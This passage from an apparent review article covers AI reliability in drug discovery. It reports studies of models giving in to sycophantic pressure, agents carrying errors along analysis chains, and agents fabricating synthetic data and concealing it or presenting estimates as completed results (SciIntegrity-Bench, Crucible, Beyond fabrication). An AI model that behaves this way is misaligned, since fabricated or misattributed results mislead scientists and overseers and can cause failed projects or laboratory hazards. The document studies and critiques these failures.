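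The researchers measured how often a model switched to the suggested option on questions it had answered correctly without a nudge. Some models change their answers after any small change to a prompt, so the researchers used switches to wrong options that nobody had suggested to estimate how many changes were due to instability, and subtracted them. A score of 0 means no sycophancy and 1 means the model always adopts the suggested answer.

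| Model | Plain nudge | Expert nudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o but, according to the paper's table, deferred to experts nearly three times as often. The paper's text instead puts GPT-5.2's score at 0.05 or less. The table is more plausible, since the paper also reports that the expert nudge lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points.

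Christophe and colleagues also claim that models trained to reason before answering are especially vulnerable to expert nudges. They base this on pairs of Qwen3 models, but their detailed results give identical figures for those pairs under the plain and expert nudges. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the claim needs a corrected analysis. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that reasoning reduced sycophancy, particularly when the model's original answer was correct.

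The effect of mentioning the user's expertise depended heavily on where the researchers mentioned it. The models resisted the wrong suggestion much better when the researchers told them in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that they were assisting a medical expert. A company could therefore get different results from the same model by changing only where it describes its users.

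### Repeated challenges and false evidence

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user challenges a model's answer. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim. They varied the user's claimed role, the evidence given for the false claim, whether the claim came with the question or after the model's answer, and whether the model's instructions included the verified answer.

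The models accepted the claim 2.5 per cent of the time when it came with the question, and 7.0 per cent of the time when it came as a challenge to a correct answer. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers counted challenges only where the model had first answered correctly. In the challenges, the odds of accepting the claim were 2.62 times as high for a supposed physician as for a layperson, and 2.19 times as high for a medical student.

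The models' rate of sycophancy rose from 2.0 per cent without evidence to 3.1 per cent when the user cited invented guidelines and an expert consensus with the question. The same kind of fabricated evidence lowered the rate from 8.7 to 5.7 per cent when the user offered it after the model had answered. The models' written reasoning included closer scrutiny of the evidence when it came later, which may explain the difference.

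Giving the model the verified answer reduced the rate from 3.7 to 1.3 per cent when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent when the user challenged the model afterwards. Grounding a model in reliable documents therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will stay consistent with them when a user disagrees.

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models tested, judged all the responses, and its own rate of sycophancy was below 1 per cent. Its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample of 480 trials, but a judge from outside the group would have been better. The results depended more on the choice of questions than on the choice of model, so a low rate on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

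The effect of false evidence also varies between models. Qwen2.5-72B became more sycophantic when the user responded to its answer with one fabricated article, whereas the average across models moved the other way. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, found a similar split in small models that read medical scans. After a model answered correctly, a simulated user argued for the opposite answer for up to ten turns, sometimes with a fabricated prescription. The prescription raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned correct answers from 45.9 to 89.6 per cent with one set of messages, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7 to 50.9 per cent with another.

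In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence and kept its correct answer, but in 362 of them it later switched to the wrong answer. A model may therefore still be influenced by a bad paper after calling it irrelevant.

Scientists are more likely to offer a model a persuasive but wrong argument than to knowingly cite a fake paper. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested the effect of such arguments on probability exercises. When the user's wrong suggestion came with a plausible justification, taken from a mistake one of the models had made earlier, performance fell by 34 per cent on average. Two other ways of presenting wrong suggestions reduced it by 11 and 7 per cent. Some of the best-performing models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were among the most easily misled by the justifications.

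### Questions about cancer treatment

Longer conversations do not always make models less reliable. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models between March and September 2025 on 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones. The simulated user was either positive or negative about each treatment. The questions began with a request for information and ended with a request for promotional text. The researchers asked them either in one conversation or separately.

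When the user's view contradicted the medical evidence, 14.4 per cent of the sets of answers were unsafe, compared with 5.1 per cent when it agreed with the evidence. Most of the difference came from alternative treatments. The unsafe rate was 15.4 per cent when the user promoted them and 1.6 per cent when the user questioned them. For standard treatments the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

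Asking the questions in one conversation reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 14.7 to 5.2 per cent. Kouzy's users asked further questions, and the model could refer back to warnings it had already given. When a user thanked it for recommending a treatment, for instance, it could point out that it had not done so. The results of Ping and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but their users told the model that its correct answer was wrong.

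Promotional writing accounted for 105 of the 111 conversations with the most serious failures, so this experiment, like the one with drug names, partly measures how readily models follow instructions. The scoring was also imprecise, because a model graded the conversations and its overall verdict matched the human one only 72.7 per cent of the time in a pilot. Unsafe rates still varied widely between models, from 0.8 to 36.8 per cent.

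### Agreement as biased evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how a model can mislead someone without telling her anything false. They imagine a user who has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and considers several hypotheses. She picks one, h*, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the model her choice.

An unbiased model would then give her evidence that reflects how the world really is. With enough of it, she would come to favour the correct hypothesis, if it was among those she was considering. A sycophantic model gives her the evidence she would expect to see if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates her belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

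p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here d₁ is the new evidence. To find the average effect, Batista and Griffiths consider every hypothesis she might have picked and all the evidence that the model might have supplied for it. The chance of receiving a particular d₁ is then:

Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀)

This sum over hypotheses is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. Her average belief in each hypothesis after the conversation therefore equals her belief before it.

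Suppose 100 researchers have the same evidence, and 30 of them propose target X while 70 propose target Y. After long conversations with a sycophantic model, each researcher is almost certain of the target she proposed. Each feels that she has learned a lot, but the group is no closer to the truth. This can happen even if none of them is biased or careless, as long as each believes that the model chose its evidence without regard to her opinion.

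Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule. A typical guess is "numbers that increase by two", but the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were, and the model showed them another sequence.

The researchers varied how GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. If someone guessed "increase by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14. Other participants saw random even numbers, sequences from a chatbot told to be agreeable, or sequences from GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on choosing them.

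With random sequences, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. Confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100 with random sequences but rose by 5.4 points with ordinary GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of the confirming chatbot, where 8.4 per cent of participants found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

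The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. With the disconfirming chatbot, 14.1 per cent of participants found the rule, which was not significantly more than with the confirming one. The large difference between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 came from a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance, and more people dropped out when they saw random sequences. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle, which is much simpler than choosing a drug target.

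Still, the experiment reproduces an important difficulty in research. The confirming chatbot's sequences all obeyed the true rule, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed a problem. Similarly, a scientist who checks each paper a model cites can miss the evidence the model left out. She would need to search for it in a published literature that already favours positive results.

### How much a "yes" is worth

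A simple example illustrates how a model's agreement affects the choice of target. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible targets, of which 100 are valid, and the model endorses 95 of the valid ones.

If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are valid, a model might endorse 95 of them. If it is sycophantic and also endorses 80 per cent of the 900 invalid targets, it makes 720 wrong endorsements. Only 95 of its 815 endorsements are then correct, so an endorsed target has about a 12 per cent chance of being valid, compared with 10 per cent for any proposed target. If the model endorses only 20 per cent of the invalid targets, it makes 180 wrong endorsements. Then 95 of its 275 endorsements are correct, and an endorsed target has about a 35 per cent chance of being valid.

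The two versions recognise valid targets equally well, so a company would have to test its model on failed targets as well as past successes to tell them apart.

The sycophantic version's rejections are still informative. It rejects 5 valid targets and 180 invalid ones, so the chance that a rejected target is valid falls to about 3 per cent. A researcher therefore has good reason to take a rejection seriously when it comes from a model that usually agrees with her.

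Asking the model again adds less evidence than it seems to, because a second answer to the same leading question is not independent of the first. Two endorsements from the stricter model would raise the chance to about 71 per cent if they were independent. The opinion of a human reviewer whom the model has already persuaded is not independent either.

These rates are invented for illustration. The experiments above used exam questions, patients' queries, medical scans and number puzzles, not scientists' own hypotheses about drug targets. Applying their results to drug discovery is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a scientist presenting an idea naturally does several things that increased agreement in the experiments. She may mention her expertise and give a plausible argument. She is also likely to state the idea in the first person, which increases sycophancy according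 to experiments cited in *SWAY* (2026).

The size of the effect could be quite different in drug discovery. A model has firm grounds to disagree with a user about a medical question with a settled answer, but not about an untested target, so it may agree more often about the target. However, a scientist may ask for criticism, which most of these simulated users did not, and that could reduce agreement.

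A company could measure the effect with its own past projects. For each target that succeeded or failed, it could ask the model for an assessment once neutrally, once as a believer and once as a sceptic. It should use unpublished results where possible, since the model may have learned the published outcomes in training.

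## Reviews of how drug-discovery agents carry errors forward

A researcher can check a chatbot's wrong answer before she uses it, but an agent usually feeds its answer straight into its own next step, where nothing marks it as doubtful.

An agent may have to copy a drug's structure from a paper and estimate how strongly the drug binds its target. Many drugs contain stereocentres, usually carbon atoms with four different groups attached, which can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. SMILES notation records the arrangement with @ or @@. If the agent writes @ instead of @@, it describes a different compound, which may not bind the target at all.

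One program then turns the text into a three-dimensional shape, another fits the shape into the target's binding pocket, and a third estimates how strongly it binds. All three work correctly, but they preserve the inverted stereocentre, so the agent gets a believable estimate for the wrong compound. Checking the molecule's formula, weight or the order in which its atoms are joined would not reveal the error, because the inversion changes none of them.

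Agents already operate ordinary chemistry software. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 models on 146 tasks, 43 of them in chemistry. The agents look at screenshots and control programs such as ChemDraw, which chemists use to draw molecules. The best agent succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on average and about 40 per cent on the hardest tasks. The benchmark gives partial credit for incomplete work, which is a reasonable way to measure a model's progress, but the next program in a chain needs the whole structure to be right.

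On 30 September 2026, the trade publication PharmaVoice published *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026). The article describes a chemistry agent that asked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary (liver or bile duct) side effect. The agent made a small mistake and carried it forward.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of n stages has a chance e of going wrong, and the stages fail independently, the chance that the whole chain is sound is:

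(1 − e)^n

If each stage has a 5 per cent error rate and errors are independent, a five-stage process has a 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent, chance of finishing without an error. With 20 stages, the chance falls to about 36 per cent.

If a check after each stage catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors, only 1 per cent of results are wrong when they reach the next stage, and the chance of a sound five-stage chain rises to 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. The repair is essential, because an agent that notices a problem and continues anyway gains nothing from the check. The drug-discovery system Mozi uses stage gates, which hold a result back until it passes.

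In practice, stages often don't fail independently. In the extreme case, one flaw, such as a corrupted data file, causes every error, so a chain is either right at all five stages or wrong at all five. With the same 5 per cent error rate, 95 per cent of chains would be sound, which is more than the formula predicts. But in the other 5 per cent, a researcher who compared the stages would find no inconsistency.

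A checking model can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If half of the errors come from a factual mistake that both models make, the checker will miss all of those, and catching 80 per cent of the rest removes only 40 per cent of the total. An error rate of 5 per cent per stage then falls to 3 per cent, and the chance of a sound five-stage chain is about 86 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the checker caught 80 per cent of all errors.

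The formula also treats every error as fatal, although some are harmless. A compound that the agent was right to reject stays rejected even if its predicted solubility is slightly wrong. So the calculation is most useful for showing how quickly small error rates add up and how much a good check helps. To estimate a real agent's failure rate, a company would need to know which errors occur and whether they change a decision.

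### Preclinical data and the wrong layer

Le, Ramasamy and colleagues at the San Francisco company LatchBio examined these errors in unusual detail in *TxBench-PP*, published in June 2026. They wrote 100 tasks based on preclinical work with small molecules. In each task, the agent receives the data files that a scientist would have at that point and must make one decision, such as which proteins a compound binds or whether to advance it. The agent writes and runs analysis code, then submits an answer, and a program marks it. Many tasks contain a trap for models that answer from memory instead of from the data.

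The researchers tested 11 models in three harnesses, the programs that run a model and give it tools. They ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, for a total of 4,800 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Pi harness did best, passing 59.3 per cent of its attempts. GPT-5.5 in Pi passed 55.3 per cent, and Grok 4.3, the weakest, passed 18.3 per cent.

Changing the harness affected pass rates about as much as moving to a new version of the model. On average, the Claude Opus models passed 4.4 percentage points more often in Pi than in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 4.6 points when both ran in Pi. A company that runs the same model in different software may therefore get a different pass rate.

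The three attempts per task also allow a rough test of whether the errors were independent. If Opus 4.8 had the same 59.3 per cent chance of passing on every attempt, it should have passed about 21 of the 100 tasks all three times and failed about 7 all three times. It passed 41 all three times and failed 28 all three times. Its errors were concentrated in particular tasks, so running it again on a task it had failed would often have produced another wrong answer.

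Le and colleagues then reviewed 1,834 of the 1,940 failed runs in Pi by hand. In most of them, the agent had looked at the data and done a plausible analysis. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71 per cent were errors of method or calibration. Method errors include skipping a quality check, choosing the wrong statistics and analysing the wrong data. Calibration errors come from setting a cutoff too loosely or too strictly.

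One method error occurred in a task about the proteasome, the machinery cells use to break down unwanted proteins. Cells mark many of these proteins with a tag called ubiquitin. The experiment had measured the same samples for traces of this tag and for phosphate groups, which cells attach to proteins for other purposes. The agent analysed the phosphate data, but the answer was in the ubiquitin data.

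This mistake could easily carry forward into later steps. The phosphate data were real and came from the right experiment, but even a perfect statistical analysis of them would have answered a different question. If the next step received only the resulting list of proteins, it would have no record of which data the list came from.

In a second task, an agent looked for the genes that cancer cells need to survive. The experiment used CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which short guide molecules direct a cut to a chosen gene. Some guides cut several similar genes, which can make a gene look essential when it isn't. The agent averaged the guides for each gene without removing the faulty ones, so its list contained many false results.

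Models made a calibration error in interpreting a test of which kinases, a large family of enzymes, a compound binds. The compound bound eight kinases strongly, with a clear gap between them and the rest, but the models carried forward all 33 with any measurable binding. A chemist who relied on that list could spend months trying to remove 25 side effects that might never have mattered.

Models were worst at choosing a justified subset from many plausible candidates. Their average pass rate was 24 per cent across four kinds of task that required this, compared with 57 per cent across four kinds that usually asked for a calculated value, a yes-or-no answer or a single name. Much of early drug discovery means cutting a long list of candidates to a short one, so this weakness affects the results that later stages depend on.

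Seven tasks closely resembled real decisions about whether to advance a compound or which compounds to prioritise, and models passed only 35 per cent of their 230 runs on these tasks. In one, no candidate should have advanced because none was both active against the tumour and safe for healthy tissue, but models often advanced one anyway. In another, they dropped a combination treatment that had strong supporting data.

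Opus 4.8 ranked first on the whole benchmark but last on the six of these decisions that allowed a full comparison, passing 4 of 18 runs. Eighteen runs are too few to show that it is worse than the other models at such decisions, but the result is a good reason not to choose a model for this work by its overall score.

The benchmark shows what kinds of error agents make, but much less about how often a real programme would fail. Its tasks contain deliberate traps, and each starts from clean data instead of an earlier answer by the agent. The 59.3 per cent figure is therefore a poor input to the chain formula, which would give a five-decision chain only a 7 per cent chance of being sound. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

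### Chemistry tools that run successfully

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, looked for similar errors in the cycle in which chemists repeatedly design, make and test molecules and analyse the results. Their benchmark, published in November, has 1,078 tasks and gives agents 75 specialised chemistry tools. They tested 14 models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models but no Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

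GLM-5.3 had the highest score, 0.545 out of 1, but scored 0.239 without the tools. Agents often ran the tools successfully and still submitted an invalid result.

The researchers sorted 9,587 failed answers by stage.

| Stage | Example of the work | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Propose a molecule that meets stated requirements | The molecule does not bind the target pocket as required |
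| Make | Choose the conditions for a reaction | The conditions differ from the published ones |
| Test | Calculate an energy by simulation | The value is too far from the reference |
| Analyse | Identify a compound from its spectra | The formula is right but the atoms are joined wrongly |

Not all of these failures would harm a project. A reaction can work under several sets of conditions, but Liu and colleagues failed any answer that differed from the published set, as well as any that received less than full marks. In the simulation tasks, for most models, more than half of the errors were within twice the permitted margin.

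The researchers' checks would also miss some errors. They marked the spectra tasks by comparing only how the atoms were connected, using the part of a standard chemical identifier that ignores stereochemistry, so a molecule with an inverted stereocentre would have counted as correct.

Individual cases show how agents present doubtful results as firm ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to compare the energies of two shapes of a molecule, but the software rejected four because they exceeded the computing budget. The agent recognised that the remaining results were insufficient, but it estimated the missing part for one shape by scaling a correction from the other and submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the correct value. A program that received that number would have no indication that half of the planned calculations never ran. An agent that described the number as the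 result of a completed calculation would also be misreporting its work.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked its preferred structure first even though a tool had correctly reported that the structure had the wrong molecular formula. It ranked a structure with the right formula second. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet the requirements, so the correct response was to submit nothing. Agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that the requirements were impossible.

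These cases matter because the 95 per cent figure above assumes that the agent acts on its checks. If it detects 80 per cent of errors but repairs only half of those, the error rate per stage is 3 per cent, the same as when the checker shares half of the agent's false beliefs.

The models also favoured general knowledge over specific evidence. GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80 per cent for one reaction after dismissing as speculative the possibility that an additive might poison the catalyst. The measured yield was 0.5 per cent. For reactions that yielded less than 20 per cent, only one of 140 predictions by the 14 models came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. A planning agent with this bias would keep choosing routes that fail in the laboratory.

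Liu and colleagues scored each task separately, so they did not measure what happens when an agent bases a synthesis plan on its own bad design.

### The right tools with the wrong inputs

An agent can also choose every tool correctly but give one the wrong data. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DrugCoding*, counted how often this happened. They built an agent, also called DrugCoding, at XDeNovo Labs in Shanghai and compared it with three general coding agents. They ran each agent with seven language models on 1,250 conversations. In each conversation, a user makes successive requests, such as predicting whether two drugs interact, and the agent must specify which tool to run and its inputs.

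| Agent | Failures in 8,750 runs | Right tools, wrong inputs | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugCoding | 232 | 132 | 14 |
| Codex | 1,040 | 611 | 60 |
| Claude Code | 1,133 | 590 | 60 |
| Kimi | 1,290 | 573 | 63 |

Most of the remaining failures were crashes or answers that the scoring program couldn't read. These failures are less dangerous in a chain because they tend to stop it.

The wrong inputs were usually molecules. In one example, two agents made for scientific work, Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench, had to copy a 44-character SMILES string but added two characters to the end. In another, the user supplied a list of 36 ones and zeros as editing instructions for a molecule. Codex returned 37 digits and Claude Code returned 38.

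DrugCoding tries to avoid copying errors by having ordinary software pass the molecule to the tool, so the language model does not have to retype it. This is sensible because software copies text exactly. However, the agents being compared also differed in their prompts and in how the researchers processed their output. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish which difference was responsible for the results.

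They also tested their own product, and matched the agents' requests against a reference without running the calculations. The counts therefore don't distinguish altered strings that might have made a tool reject the request, exposing the mistake, from those that might have produced a normal-looking prediction for a different molecule.

### Hallucinations and errors of judgement

The agent that analysed the phosphate data made an error of scientific judgement rather than hallucinating. Under the classification used in the TxBench-PP review, errors of judgement were clearly more common than hallucinations. Most of the identifiable scientific errors concerned method or calibration, and the rest included misread images, reliance on memorised literature and claims that the data did not support.

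Poor judgment and fabrication can be hard to separate. In one TxBench-PP task, a model searched for the strongest link in the data between a gene's activity and cells' response to a compound. It correctly found a vanadium compound and the gene SLC26A2, then discarded this result and reported a well-known pair from the literature, elesclomol and FDX1. That pair is real, but it was not the strongest link in these data. In another task, models invented a strict cutoff and used it to reject proteins that a compound did bind, which was both a bad choice of cutoff and a fabrication.

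Crucible does not show whether poor methods or invented numbers are more common, because Liu and colleagues sorted answers by what was wrong with them, and a wrong energy could come from either. In the DrugCoding comparison, about half the failures involved inputs that differed from what the user had supplied. An altered molecule fits the definition of a hallucination because its source does not support it, but it is more like a typing mistake than an invented paper.

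The balance between invented content and other errors probably depends on the task. These agents had data files and working tools, so they had less need to invent anything than a chatbot that answers from memory. A company that checked data-analysis agents only for invented facts and references would miss most of the errors that Le and colleagues found. It would also need someone to check whether the agent used the right data and a reasonable cutoff.

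### Nine campaigns replayed

Most of these tests examine single decisions. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (October 2026), Llompart, Guner and colleagues instead followed an agent called MAGI, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, through several rounds of lead optimisation, each building on the last. They replayed nine past projects: four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca.

The researchers gave MAGI one starting compound and four related compounds that had been measured, and hid the other compounds that chemists had gone on to make. In each of five rounds, MAGI proposed new molecules, either by writing them itself or by running REINVENT 4, a specialised program for generating molecules. Predictive models then estimated properties such as solubility or potency, and MAGI used these estimates to choose about five molecules for the next round.

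Six of the nine campaigns met their main objective. Llompart and colleagues conclude that success depended mainly on whether the predictive models were reliable for the molecules in question, rather than on which method generated them.

One GSK campaign shows how a bad predictor can mislead an agent. The goal was to raise a compound's solubility from 330 micromolar to about 1,300. The solubility predictor's training data stopped at about 200, so even the starting compound was outside its range. The predictor could still return a number for any molecule, but it had no examples of sufficiently soluble compounds to learn from. MAGI responded by also optimising a related measure of solubility. Its proposals improved on that measure, but the campaign missed its original goal.

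The chain formula is misleading here because the same predictor scored the molecules in all five rounds, so the rounds were not separate chances to go wrong or to notice a problem. If the predictor wrongly favours a certain chemical group, each round will select more molecules with that group, and the scores the agent receives will improve.

The evidence for the study's main conclusion is weaker than it seems. For renin, a target in high blood pressure, the campaign failed and the predictor did rank the hidden compounds poorly, with a correlation of about 0.31. But the campaign for another protein, MMP8, also failed, even though its predictor had a correlation above 0.4, like the predictors in the two successful Sanofi campaigns. The study also used the predictors to judge whether a campaign had succeeded, since nobody made the new molecules. A predictor that scored molecules too highly could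 therefore have made a failed campaign look successful.

MAGI has one useful safeguard against invented results. If a predictor returns no value, the system records it as missing and never lets the language model estimate it. A similar rule would have stopped DeepSeek-V4-Pro from filling in its missing energy value.

Human review of the molecules might not have helped much. In a blinded test with 28 questions, four chemists could not tell MAGI's proposals from the compounds the companies had made. They found its reasoning plausible but incomplete. Four people are a small sample, but the result suggests that a molecule can look sensible to an expert even if the score that selected it is unreliable.

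A second predictor can help if it works differently from the first. For the Sanofi projects, the researchers also used Boltz-2, which predicts how a molecule and a protein fit together, and compared its estimates with those of the models trained on each project's own compounds. The two agreed well only for MMP8. Llompart and colleagues suggest that this was because public databases already contained similar molecules, so both methods had learned much the same information. Their agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than two independent predictions would have been. The disagreements on the other three targets were a warning that at least one predictor was wrong.

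## Comparisons of agents' reports with their own records

An agent can report a predictor's score accurately or inaccurately, whether the predictor is good or bad. To find out which it did, someone has to compare the agent's final report with the records of its run.

A reviewer starts by listing the claims she can check, such as "we compared 200 patients" or "treatment lowered the marker by 30 per cent". For each one, she looks for the evidence that should exist if the claim is true: a logged command, code that carries out the method described, or a value in a results file. A claim is traceable if she finds this evidence. Otherwise, the records may contradict the claim, as when the report describes ten repetitions and the log shows nine, or a reported number may belong to a different experiment, or the files may contain no trace of the work. She also notes whether the report admits the problem,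 because an agent that says it used simulated data has not misreported its work.

The log of an agent's tool calls is more trustworthy than many of its other files, because the program that runs the agent writes the log. The agent writes those other files itself and can put invented content in them.

### Tasks with no honest way to finish

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave agents tasks that they were not supposed to be able to finish honestly. The benchmark, which came out in May, has 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of trap. In one, the agent must analyse the vibrations of several machines, but the data file contains column headings and no rows. In another, it must use a particular commercial language model but has no key to access it. The correct response is to stop and explain the problem. (A few tasks do seem to allow an honest report. In one about a hospital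 triage tool, the agent only had to mention the tool's bad results alongside its good ones.)

The researchers ran seven models in a simple agent that could write files, run code, and end a task by declaring it done or by quitting with a reason. They checked each report and log against a list of violations written in advance. They classed 36 of the 231 runs (15.6 per cent) as explicit misconduct and another 43 as flawed work without misconduct. Their headline figure of 34.2 per cent combines the two, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

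| Trap | Explicit misconduct | Misconduct or flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot use the required tool or method | 7 of 21 runs | 20 of 21 |
| Data are missing | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| A written procedure has gaps | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| A correlation looks like a cause | 4 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Odd readings, weak evidence or conflicting records (three traps) | 11 of 63 | 16 of 63 |
| An easier benchmark or simpler method is available (two traps) | 2 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
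| The agent could tune on test data or report only good scores (two traps) | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The models followed familiar rules of data science, such as not tuning on the test data, but did badly in situations where they should have stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one of its 33 runs, GPT-5.2 in two, DeepSeek V3.2 in three, Gemini 3.1 Pro in five, Qwen3.5 in six, GLM 5 in seven and Kimi 2.5 in 12. All of these models now have newer versions. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed, so small differences between models mean little.

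The agents' instructions also make these rates hard to apply to ordinary use. The system prompt said that no human would answer questions and forbade "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty", so an agent could be honest only by disobeying. A tool for quitting was available, but its description called quitting a project failure.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this pressure on the three missing-data tasks. They ran each model three times with the instructions to keep going and three times without them, leaving the task unchanged. With the pressure, agents made up synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and concealed it in 13. Without it, they made up data in 35 runs and concealed it in two. The pressure therefore made agents much more likely to conceal made-up data, although they made it up about as often.

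According to the paper's abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data, but the detailed results show that GPT-5.2 did not do so in any of its 18 runs. The other six did so when given the empty vibration file under pressure. Each disclosed the substitution in some runs and hid it in others, even though the prompt was identical and the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible. A company that got an honest report from a single test of an agent would therefore have little evidence about whether the next report would be honest.

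### Synthetic data presented as results

The substitution usually follows the same steps. The agent tries to load the data or run a tool and fails. It writes a script that generates plausible values, then runs a real analysis on them, so the later part of the log looks normal. The agent then reports the output as a finding.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the empty vibration file and reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 millimetres per second, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. The script that generated the data looked like an ordinary data-preparation step, so a reviewer would have had to open the original file to find the problem.

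Agents fill gaps in procedures in a similar way. Kimi had to turn incomplete laboratory notes on making copper nanoparticles into usable instructions. For details marked as missing in the notes, it supplied a centrifuge speed and a solvent for stopping the reaction, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. Yang and colleagues point out that such an invented detail could cause a laboratory accident.

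*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The agent, MiniMax-M3, was combining studies of weight gain, but one paper's numbers were in images that the agent's reading tool could not interpret. The tool reported this and declined to estimate the numbers. The agent then calculated averages from an assumed baseline and reported pooled effects with confidence intervals. The researchers regard the case as borderline because the agent labelled this step a reconstruction and some of its other data were real. The confidence intervals were still meaningless, because they measured the uncertainty of numbers that nobody had observed.

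In 2025, Hui Chen and colleagues reported a much higher rate of such failures in MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases the researchers inspected. This figure includes faults other than fabrication and describes models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not measure how often current agents fabricate results.

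Later researchers have separated the two. Fei and colleagues found invented measurements, tables or charts in three of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, three of 100 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Their tasks and definitions differ too much from those in MLR-Bench to show how far the rate has fallen, but the results suggest that outright invention is now uncommon in the strongest models, at least when nothing in the task is designed to provoke it.

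### Real numbers attached to the wrong claims

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) showed why searching an agent's files for a number does not work as a check on whether the agent invented it. The study covered 135 papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 on research integrity. Astra was also one of the nine agents and had the most passes, 11 out of 15. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 30 of the papers and passed 12, while Astra had passed six of the same 30, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

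Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. On average across the benchmark, agents failed 52 per cent of the judge's checks on whether the paper matched the code, compared with 1 per cent of its checks for results written directly into the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 papers and traced them by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six did not appear at all. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but only as something else.

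Some papers gave a standard deviation as an average error, or one run's result as the average of three. Another reported a competing method's score as the new method's. In drug research, the same mistake might mean reporting one compound's potency as another's. Because the number is in the files, it would pass a check that only searches for it there, as 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers did in this study.

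The researchers also changed each reported number slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, and searched the files for the altered versions. About 88 per cent of them appeared in the files by coincidence.

This weakens their conclusion that most unsupported numbers were real ones in the wrong place. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented numbers matched as often as the altered ones did, about 47 would still have appeared somewhere in the records, which is how many did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, such as the number of seconds a step took. The rest matched related results, which is better evidence of misattribution, but the researchers don't report how many matches were of each kind.

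They also built a program that checks a number's context as well as its value. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching value in the files. It certifies a match only if enough of the words overlap and slightly altered versions of the number all score worse. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting. Of the 85 numbers it certified in the hand-checked sample, 78 were correct.

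However, the program failed to certify about half of the correct numbers in that sample, so an uncertified number is not evidence of fabrication. Agents sometimes compute a value while writing and never save it. A log that recorded where each number came from would make the comparison easier.

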